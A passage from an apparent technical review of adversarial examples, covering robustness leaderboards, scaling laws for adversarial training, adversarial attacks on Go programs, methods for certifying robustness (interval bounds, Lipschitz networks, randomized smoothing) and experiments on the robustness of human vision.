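| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 100% |
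| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | ViT-L/2, trained for this budget | 97.00% | 86.06% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, top of the leaderboard | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

At these budgets, "nearly every" does not describe the best adversarially trained networks or most of the others. Only six of the 99 entries on the CIFAR-10 list have known errors near at least 90 percent of the images they classify correctly, and one of the six is the network with ordinary training. In Bunzel's count for that list, the average robust network has a clean accuracy of 87.49 percent and a robust accuracy of 53.44 percent, so it has known errors near about 39 percent of the images it classifies correctly.

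The ImageNet figure of 21 percent may be somewhat too low. MeanSparse is the extra operation in the second and seventh CIFAR-10 entries. For the second entry, Bunzel reports the AutoAttack score, a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse has since lowered it to 73.10 percent. If such an attack lowered the ImageNet score by the same amount, the share of correctly classified images that can be attacked successfully would be 24 percent.

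All these shares are lower limits, so the sentence could still be true if the attacks missed enough errors. For 90 percent of the leading network's correct images to have a nearby error, its true robust accuracy would have to be 9.4 percent, and the attacks would have to have missed errors near 87 percent of the images where they found none. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of nearly that size in "Ensemble everything everywhere", but that defence masked its gradients. Accuracy measured for adversarial training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8 percent robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network with twenty steps of PGD, and the leaderboard's figure for their method is 44.04 percent.

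Restricting the sentence to the most accurate networks could save it only if the cutoff is above the accuracy of the standard WideResNet-28-10. Two leaderboard entries that combine an ordinary network with a robust one label slightly more unaltered images correctly than that network does, 95.19 and 95.23 percent, and nearby errors are known for 27 and 29 percent of the images, respectively. Wu and colleagues' transformer labels more unaltered images correctly than either entry and has known errors near fewer of them. However, the best CIFAR-10 classifier of any kind reaches 99.5 percent, according to Bunzel, and no network on the robust list comes within four points of that. On ImageNet the gap is at least 9.5 points. Every network accurate enough to close the gap could be fragile, and the leaderboard has no entry that would show otherwise.

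### Larger budgets

The share of correctly classified images with errors nearby cannot shrink as the budget grows, and for ordinary networks it grows quickly. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) attacked ViT-S/16, a vision transformer, with 40 steps of PGD at four increasing ℓ∞ budgets. Its accuracy fell from 77.6 percent without an attack to 55.4, 24.6, 10.2 and 1.0 percent. The attack therefore found errors near 29 percent of its correct images at the smallest budget and 99 percent at the largest, so whether "nearly every" is true of this network depends on the budget.

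A large enough budget has the same effect on a robust network, but the result then means little. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture grey, so the leading CIFAR-10 network would lose the correct label on at least 89 percent of the images it had classified correctly. This would not count as a failure of the network, because a grey square doesn't show a horse or a ship. Somewhere between 8/255 and 0.5, every classifier becomes vulnerable in this sense, even a perfect one, and vulnerability no longer implies error. This change may begin near the low end of that range, since a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues found that people also misread some of the altered images at 8/255.

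### How robustness grows with scale

The leading network of 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.87 percent on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. Perturbations of that size could make it misclassify 28 percent of the images it otherwise classified correctly. The current leader has cut that share to 21 percent with a larger network and far more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much more the same approach could improve robustness.

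They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on images from generative models trained to imitate CIFAR-10. Different generators and settings produced seven datasets, whose quality they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images. FID ranged from 35.5 for the worst dataset to 1.65 for the best. Training sets contained between 5 and 100 million images, and with rare exceptions they trained a network on each image only once. In total, the study used hundreds of training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

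They then fitted a formula for the test loss L, which combines the loss on plain images with the loss on attacked ones. For a network with N parameters and D training images of perfect quality, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last, E, is the loss that remains however large they become. For imperfect images, the formula lets B and E depend on the FID. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated A, B, E and the two exponents from 40 runs on the best dataset, and the effect of quality from three others. The fitted formula accurately predicted the losses on two datasets they had left out of the fit.

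By this formula, the best way to use more compute is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Applying it produced a network of 79 million parameters that reached a robust accuracy of 71.59 percent. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and the same amount of compute, had reached 70.69 percent. Training with more compute then produced the record of 73.71 percent.

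The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90 percent too, and estimate that matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their own best network took a little over 10²¹. They count about 7,822 operations per parameter per training image, so if the numbers of parameters and images keep growing together, 10³⁰ operations would mean around ten trillion parameters and as many generated images, each 32 pixels wide.

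The ceiling comes from a curve fitted to WideResNets trained in one way on one dataset, and reaching 10³⁰ operations means extending that curve about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. The formula also assumes that the loss has a floor, and the data only determine its height. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two other formulas and regard all three as supporting the same conclusions, but one of these two, a plain power law for the lowest loss at each level of computing, has no floor. For one of the better datasets, it forecasts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the floors of 0.56 and 0.55 given by the other formulas. The paper's abstract concludes that "perfect robustness is impossible", but this is an extrapolation from a curve and lacks the force of the theorems about spheres and cubes.

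If the ceiling on robust accuracy is real, it is evidence against the usual claim about adversarial vulnerability, because a network with 90 percent robust accuracy would have errors near at most a tenth of the images it classifies correctly.

Wu and colleagues have since reported results for four transformers, which they trained on generated images from the 2023 paper whose method Bartoldson and colleagues followed. A medium-sized transformer trained for 2,000 passes, each the length of the original training set, had a robust accuracy of 71.31 percent. A larger one trained for as long reached 72.17 percent, and tripling the training of the medium one raised its accuracy to 72.52 percent. The large transformer trained for 10,000 passes reached 74.97 percent. If a pass is 50,000 images, that comes to 500 million, the same number that Bartoldson and colleagues used to train their best network,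 so the change of architecture gained a little over one percentage point. These results fit the slow improvement that the scaling law predicts, though four networks are too few to test it.

### Size without adversarial training

All of that growth depends on adversarial training. Larger models and datasets seem to help much less by themselves. In 2021, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* compared convolutional networks first trained on very large photo collections, one with about a billion Instagram pictures, with smaller networks trained only on ImageNet. The networks trained on more data had similar or lower robust accuracy.

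The 2025 comparison of 36 vision models looks more encouraging at first. One of its tests uses ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by effects such as blur, noise and simulated weather. Four DINOv2 networks of different sizes learned from the same collection of unlabeled images, and their failure rates, from the smallest network to the largest, are 28.3, 19.3, 11.4 and 9.6 percent. More training data had a smaller effect. For two CLIP networks of nearly the same design, which learn to match pictures with captions, a collection five times as large lowered the rate only from 38.4 to 37.5 percent.

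But nobody chose the blur and noise in ImageNet-C to fool a particular network. Sutton and colleagues showed that random changes rarely reach errors that a gradient attack finds immediately, so a network can become much better at classifying corrupted photographs while its nearest errors remain just as close. CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples despite its large training set. Salvatore and colleagues measured the range of inputs that CLIP confidently assigns to a given category and found it much closer to that of standard networks than to that of human categories. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports only the claim that larger networks are somewhat less vulnerable when trained on adversarial examples, and nobody has shown that size alone brings the same benefit.

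### Go programs

Deep networks also have adversarial failures outside image labeling, including in the board game Go. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than any human. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was a poor Go player by ordinary standards. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it could no longer be saved. Other Go programs shared the weakness, and strong human players could learn the method and win with it unaided.

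Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They used a version of KataGo trained on positions from such attacks, trained another through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

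The rules of Go determine who has won, so there is no dispute about whether the program made a mistake, as there can be with photographs. However, "nearby" is hard to define for Go positions. We could count how many of the board's 361 points differ between two positions, but changing a single point can turn a won position into a lost one, so a program that treats the two differently may be right. The attacker also plays a whole game of legal moves to reach a position KataGo misjudges, rather than slightly altering a given one.

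These experiments show that a very strong program has errors and that an opponent can steer it into them. They do not measure how far a typical position lies from the nearest error, which is what the empirical claim is about. The sample is also narrow, since the leading Go programs all learned mainly by playing against themselves and could share a weakness for that reason.

### Language models

People also speak of adversarial examples for language models, but it is unclear what counts as a small change to text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Counting changed words is a poor measure, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning and change almost every word. Measuring distance by meaning would be closer to what we want, but it requires a way to judge meaning, usually another language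 model, which makes errors of its own.

One advantage of measuring a change to a sentence by the number of words replaced is that the possible changes are finite. With a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace one word, and a computer could try them all. But there are about 475 billion ways to replace two.

Many attacks on language models add text or rewrite the whole request with no limit on distance, so the result isn't near the original in the sense used in image research. Often there is also no single correct answer, which leaves the error region undefined. Salvatore and colleagues think it likely that for any next token there are exponentially many meaningless sequences after which a model would confidently predict it. They suggest this as a direction for future work and did not test it. Even if they are right, it would still be an open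 question whether any of those sequences are close to ordinary sentences.

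## Proofs that an input has no nearby error

A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input within a stated radius, measured in a stated norm, alters the label a particular network gives it. If that label is correct, the input has no adversarial example within the radius. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a later attack might still find one. Certified accuracy counts only inputs that have both a certificate and the correct label.

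*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius of an image, from conservative methods, which either prove that none exists or give no answer. A conservative method may give no answer even when the image is safe.

### Interval bounds and branching

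Interval bound propagation starts from a box that contains every allowed input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that each unit's value cannot leave. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes each range by its centre and radius. For a weighted sum, the new centre is the weighted sum of the old centres, plus any constant term. The new radius is the sum of the old radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of the range with 0.

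An example network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, each of which can change by up to 0.1 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1). Its two hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The output is f = 0.35 − h₁ − h₂, and the label is "yes" if f is positive. With the inputs unchanged, f is 0.25, so the label is "yes".

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.1 and radius 0.2, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The difference x₂ − x₁ lies between −0.3 and 0.1.
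2. After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.3, and h₂ between 0 and 0.1.
3. The output is therefore at least 0.35 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.05.

The label is safe, but this lower bound is negative and so doesn't prove it. The two hidden units can never be positive at the same time, so f equals 0.35 − |x₁ − x₂| and never falls below 0.05 within this budget. Interval bounds don't capture this because they treat each unit's range separately. They can certify this input only for budgets below 0.0875, while the nearest change of label is 0.125 away.

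Branching recovers the missing information by splitting the allowed inputs into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.3, so f is at least 0.05. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 0.1, so f is at least 0.25. The output is positive in both cases, which proves that the label cannot change.

Branch-and-bound programs apply this idea to larger networks. They pick a unit whose input could be positive or negative, split the problem into one case for each sign, and calculate new bounds for each case. They discard every case with a positive lower bound and split the others again. With enough time the method is exact, and its guarantee is deterministic. But k such units produce up to 2ᵏ cases, or about a billion for k = 30. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete.

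De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image for a seven-layer convolutional network. Verification took less than 8 hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and about 12 days for ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units.

These programs can certify few images unless the network was trained with certification in mind. De Palma ran branch-and-bound on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that had a robust accuracy of 73.3 percent under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. It certified only 1.2 percent of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, another such network had a robust accuracy of 41.6 percent, and branch-and-bound certified none of the 500. The lack of a certificate is therefore very weak evidence that an error lies nearby.

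Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the true label's score with the others on an attacked image and again using interval bounds, then trains on a weighted average of the two comparisons. It also trains the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. At 2/255, the resulting network had slightly lower robust accuracy than the one it imitated, 70.7 percent, but the program certified 64.4 percent of the same 500 images.

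### Networks with a limited slope

Another approach is to build the network so that its scores cannot change quickly. Suppose that a change of ℓ2 length r moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L·r, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. One score can fall while another rises, so the difference between two scores can change by up to √2·L·r. The label is safe as long as this is less than the margin, the top score minus the next highest. As Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, the certified radius is

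margin/(√2·L).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.141, or 36/255. Certifying the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires a margin of 0.71.

Calculating L exactly is NP-hard for general networks, but the product of the layers' constants is never smaller than L. For ordinary networks that product is usually far too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the product is about a million, even if no change is doubled by every layer. Researchers therefore build layers whose constant is 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

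In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) combine orthogonal matrices with a step that shifts some values by one position in the picture. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the picture and perhaps reverse the sign of its values. Their largest network has about two billion parameters. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent.

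These certificates are deterministic, and each needs only one forward pass, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. But the limit on the network's slope makes it harder to train the network to fit the data with large margins.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues certify a new classifier built from an existing one. Let f be any classifier, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of x. The smoothed classifier g gives x the label that f is most likely to give these noisy copies. If f gives them label A with probability p, where p is more than one half, the certificate gives a distance that x can move without changing g's label.

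1. Let S be the set of images that f labels A. Noise centred on x lands in S with probability p. If the image moves by δ, the noise centres on x + δ instead, and the probability of landing in S may fall.
2. The ratio of the new noise density to the old one depends only on the position along the direction of δ, and it rises in that direction. Among all sets with probability p under the old noise, the one with the lowest probability under the new noise therefore consists of everything behind a flat cut perpendicular to δ.
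3. Along any direction, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so this cut lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. It lies only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ from x + δ. The new noise therefore lands in the set with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. This is more than one half whenever ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so g still answers A.

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate a network's distance to an error. Their estimate assumed a flat boundary, but the proof here does not, because it allows for the worst possible set. The guarantee applies only to g, and f may still have an error very close to x. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed if p is all we know about f.

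In practice p is unknown and has to be estimated. The classifier labels 100 noisy copies of the image, and the most common label is chosen. It then labels another 100,000 copies, which give a lower limit for p at 99.9 percent confidence. If 99,000 of them get the chosen label, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the radius is 0.57. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and the procedure has at most a 0.1 percent chance of returning a false certificate for a given image.

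The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the largest radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.95, and a million copies would raise it only to about 1.09. More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognize. On ImageNet, accuracy without an attack fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 44 percent at σ = 1.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds in 2019. Predicting its label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the picture, but the program gave no answer for 12 percent of images because the vote was too close.

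Smoothing works with an f of any size or design. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), a diffusion model, which is a type of image generator, removes the noise, and a large pretrained transformer then classifies the denoised image. The transformer labels 88.6 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

The table shows results from 2025 and 2026, along with the smoothing results from 2019. The last column is the share of correctly classified images that have a certificate, calculated as certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

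| Network | Dataset | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Correct images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma, CC-Dist | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 79% |
| De Palma, CC-Dist | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 64% |
| De Palma, CC-Dist | ImageNet, 64×64 | ℓ∞ 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 49% |
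| Lai and colleagues, BRONet-M | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 36/255 | 81.1% | 76.1% | 69.9% | 86% |
| Lai and colleagues, BRONet-M | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 72/255 | 81.1% | 69.7% | 55.3% | 68% |
| Lai and colleagues, BRONet-M | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 108/255 | 81.1% | 62.6% | 40.4% | 50% |
| Hu and colleagues, LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 36/255 | 92.7% | Not reported | 81.7% | 88% |
| Hu and colleagues, LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 72/255 | 92.7% | Not reported | 68.6% | 74% |
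| Hu and colleagues, LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 108/255 | 92.7% | Not reported | 55.8% | 60% |
| Hu and colleagues, LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ2 36/255 | 57.0% | Not reported | 41.2% | 72% |
| Hu and colleagues, LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ2 1 | 41.0% | Not reported | 22.4% | 55% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | ImageNet | ℓ2 0.5 | 67% | Not reported | 49% | 73% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | ImageNet | ℓ2 1 | 57% | Not reported | 37% | 65% |

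Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt has the best results among Lipschitz networks, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 is well below what smoothing reached in 2019. The smoothing result comes from only 500 images and holds with a stated level of confidence, while LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic. De Palma acknowledges that Lipschitz networks do better than CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that perturbation size. CC-Dist's settings were also tuned on the test images, so its accuracy on new images may be slightly lower than reported.

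At 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy is only 1.35 percentage points below its accuracy under attack, so we know its true robust accuracy almost exactly. For BRONet-M, the gap grows from 6.2 points at the smallest radius to 22.2 at the largest. For each image that withstood the attack but was not certified, either AutoAttack missed a nearby error or the proof was too weak to rule one out.

A weak proof is the more likely explanation for much of BRONet-M's gap. The certificate assumes that the scores change in the most harmful direction, at the fastest rate the network allows, all the way to the boundary. Interpolating between the certified figures suggests that about 62.6 percent of test images have a certified radius of at least 54/255. The same share survives AutoAttack at 108/255, so the certified radius is about half the distance at which the attack begins to succeed.

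The networks that do best under attack still score much higher than those with certificates. The leading CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent at 8/255, more than twice CC-Dist's certified accuracy. Some of the difference may come from errors that attacks have missed, but CC-Dist also does much worse under attack, so part of it comes from training for certificates.

### What the certificates refute

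The claim that nearly every correctly classified input has a misclassified one nearby is false for every network in the table at the stated radius. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, at most 12 percent of the correctly classified test images can have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 36/255. Certified accuracy can be even higher on simpler images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists a smoothed MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 96.9 percent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75. The leaderboard results were also evidence against the claim, but a better attack could overturn them.

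LipNeXt also refutes the data claim for CIFAR-10 at these radii, as long as such small changes leave the true labels the same. It misclassifies 7.3 percent of test images, yet 81.7 percent are provably safe at 36/255, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points for 10,000 test images. Prescott and colleagues had already used half-spaces to show that a robust classifier exists mathematically, and Pal and colleagues had proved the same for classes that are far enough apart, but LipNeXt is a robust classifier that has been trained.

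The CIFAR-10 certificates in the table stop at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42, and larger radii remain open. The random-weight theorems put errors at a distance of the order of 0.5 for a typical CIFAR-10 image, so the certificates would not contradict those theorems even if the theorems applied to trained networks. Smoothing has reached larger radii on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified 12 percent of images at a radius of 3 with a classifier that labeled 44 percent correctly.

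A certificate in one norm may guarantee little in another. An ℓ2 radius of r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√n, because an attacker may change all n values at once. For CIFAR-10, a radius of 108/255 covers just under two grey steps per value, and for a 224×224 colour picture, a radius of 1 covers about two thirds of one grey step. A larger BRONet has a certified accuracy of 57.2 percent at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 21.0 percent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

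The certificates also don't show whether the images they fail to cover have errors nearby. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt correctly labels 11 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images but cannot certify them. Some may have errors within that radius, and others may be safe but have margins too small for the proof.

### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ changes

To certify an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on a 224×224 colour image, randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise must certify an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. If the classifier returns the same class for a fraction p = 0.99 of noisy copies, the noise's standard deviation σ must be about 2.6, which is more than twice the range from black to white.

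Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 7×7 block of a 224×224 picture reduces the noise from 2.6 to about 0.37 and leaves a 32×32 picture, which a classifier may still recognize. The noise reduction would exactly cancel the effect of the extra dimensions if larger pictures only repeated the same pixels, but real pictures contain fine detail that the averaging removes.

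They also suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. For ℓ∞, one obstacle remains whatever the shape of the noise. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is independent, with standard deviation s. Its average over d values is nearly normal, with standard deviation s/√d. Let f return A whenever the average value of the noisy picture is below a cutoff, chosen so that 99 percent of noisy copies get that label. Raising every pixel value by 2.33s/√d reduces that share to one half. A certificate based only on p, the share of noisy copies labeled A, must allow for this f, so it cannot cover a larger ℓ∞ change. Normal noise already achieves this radius.

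*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions a line of negative results on smoothing. The argument above limits the radius that can be certified from p alone, not how robust the smoothed classifier is. A proof that used more information about f could certify a larger radius.

### Rounding errors

Most certificates are proofs about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* to find inputs that violated an exact verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which a conservative verifier gave wrong results.

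They first adjusted the brightness of a test image and then attacked the adjusted version. The resulting input was outside the certified radius of the original image. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports an adversarial example within the certified radius of an unaltered test image, which directly contradicts the certificate.

Very small weights can cause a more extreme failure. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with one input x and two scores, wx and −wx, where w is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The network's label changes at x = 0, but an earlier certifier calculated a Lipschitz bound of 0, which implies that no change to the input can alter the label. The square of such a small number is zero in single-precision arithmetic, so a calculated length can also be zero. The paper's own certifier, which is formally verified,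 gives a bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is far larger than necessary but safe.

Another remedy is interval arithmetic that accounts for rounding and returns a range guaranteed to contain the exact result. The proof must also cover the network as it runs, where rounding can vary. *TAO* (2025) points out that the order of additions, which affects rounding, may differ between runs and between machines.

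Approximations in building a network can also invalidate its certificates. Lai and colleagues tested LOT, an earlier method that makes matrices orthogonal by repeated approximation. With a common choice of starting weights, the matrices were still not orthogonal after 50 rounds, so the assumption that L = 1 was unjustified. Small deviations matter less, because if each of 32 layers stretched changes in its input by 0.1 percent, L would be at most 1.033, and reducing every certified radius by about 3 percent would make the certificates valid again.

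## Human vision as evidence that robust classification is possible

Most of the certified classifiers handle only small images or small radii. People seem to be a much better example of a robust classifier. They recognize photographs of any ordinary size, and they usually see the perturbations that fool networks as faint noise, if they notice them at all. If people are robust at a given budget, the data claim is false for natural images at that budget, though the network claim could still hold.

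In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argue that if the brain resisted a class of adversarial examples, this would prove that resistance is possible. They note that researchers similarly expected object recognizers to be possible, before anyone had built a working one, because the brain recognizes objects.

Human vision shows that robust classification is possible only if people give the right label under every change within the perturbation budget, including changes nobody has shown them. The observation that people ignore the usual attacks is not enough to establish this. The argument also requires a standard for the right label that isn't simply whatever people say.

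An attacker can compute a network's gradient from its weights, but nobody can do this for a brain. Researchers therefore test people on images made to fool networks. Many fragile networks would pass this test, because changes made to fool one network often fail to fool another.

### Attacks carried over from networks

Elsayed and colleagues made transfer more likely by attacking ten ImageNet networks at once and adding a layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye. Their perturbations, with an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, were visible to people. Each image was shown to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask, and they chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, some images carried the same perturbation upside down, which hardly affected networks.

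Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked images than on controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with the same numbers of participants, and gives the difference in error rate between attacked and control images as 4 to 9 percentage points.

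In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an image of an airplane perturbed towards "dog". At a perturbation budget of 40/255, they picked the target label more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than degrade the image.

People with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback connections in the brain, which the networks lack, may correct the mistake when there is time, or people may be just as vulnerable to other perturbations that attacks on such networks do not find.

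Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, with about 390 people in each of three experiments. In one experiment, people saw two copies of a picture, for example one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the more cat-like copy. At 2/255, their choices matched the perturbation 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The choices of a network not used to make the images matched it 85.3 percent of the time. Averaged over all four budgets, people's preference was 5 to 7 points above chance.

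People can have this preference even if neither copy looks like a cat to them, so it doesn't count as an error. When people had to say what a single image showed, they made few mistakes even with perturbations of 16/255. The perturbations shift human judgment slightly in the same direction as the network's, but usually not enough to change the label a person gives.

People can also guess which label a network will assign to an image without being fooled themselves. In one experiment from *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 87 percent of subjects identified the network's label more often than chance. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement fell almost to chance with controls for the choice of images and labels.

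### Attacks carried over from robust networks

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people far more than those made with ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 224×224 colour images to 119 online participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. When the perturbations were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 30, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Perturbations of the same norm from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

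Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short viewing does not explain the result. People were only somewhat more robust than the networks. Reducing people's accuracy by the same amount took a perturbation about twice as large as it did for a second robust network of the same type.

An ℓ2 length of 30 is well below the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. But it is about five times the maximum under the leaderboard's ImageNet budget of 4/255, and it means a root-mean-square change of 20 grey steps per value. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, note that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget above about 20 can paste in another object. Someone who then reports the new object is correct. The experiment therefore shows that human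 labels can change at this distance, but not that people are fragile at the budgets used to test networks.

### An attack on neurons

Guo and colleagues came closest to a gradient attack on a brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that contributes to object recognition. They fitted a network to the recordings and used its gradients to design image perturbations for each site, with ℓ2 norms between 1 and 10. Then they showed the monkey each altered image for 100 milliseconds, recorded the responses and refitted the network, repeating this cycle over six days.

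The effect of a change of length 1 on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last. The same neurons had seemed much more stable when the attacker's model of them was worse. Experiments on people's choices have not involved repeatedly fitting the attacker's model, so they may underestimate human vulnerability in the same way.

By the last day, the neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network, relative to each one's normal range of response, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The measured sensitivity of the neural sites is a lower limit, because the fitted network was still imperfect. On average, a perturbation slightly longer than 2.5 made a site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its most preferred category. In a separate test, people trying to detect changes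 of length 1 were right 51 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent.

However, each perturbation targeted one neural site, which does not label images, and a decision that combines many sites could stay the same. Guo and colleagues consider it equally possible that later processing corrects the errors and that primate recognition is less robust than it seems. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) applies similar attacks to network models of human brain scans, but notes that their effect on real brain responses is unknown.

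### Nobody has targeted a particular person

A recent experiment suggests how much it matters whether an attack targets the classifier being tested. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet networks labelled differently. They searched for pictures that would make both networks confident in their conflicting labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

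The four networks matched people's answers only 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on images aimed at the network being tested, no better than chance, and 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time on images aimed at other networks. Each network thus looked much closer to human vision when it was not the target, but people have only ever been tested on images aimed at something else. Reznik and colleagues accept that individuals may have hidden weaknesses, which are hard to find because targeting one observer is difficult.

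They also tested 17 other robust networks, which agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Robust networks are therefore imperfect stand-ins for people, so attacks designed on them probably miss some perturbations that would work on people. But the pictures were not made by altering photographs, so the experiment does not measure how much a photograph must change before people misclassify it.

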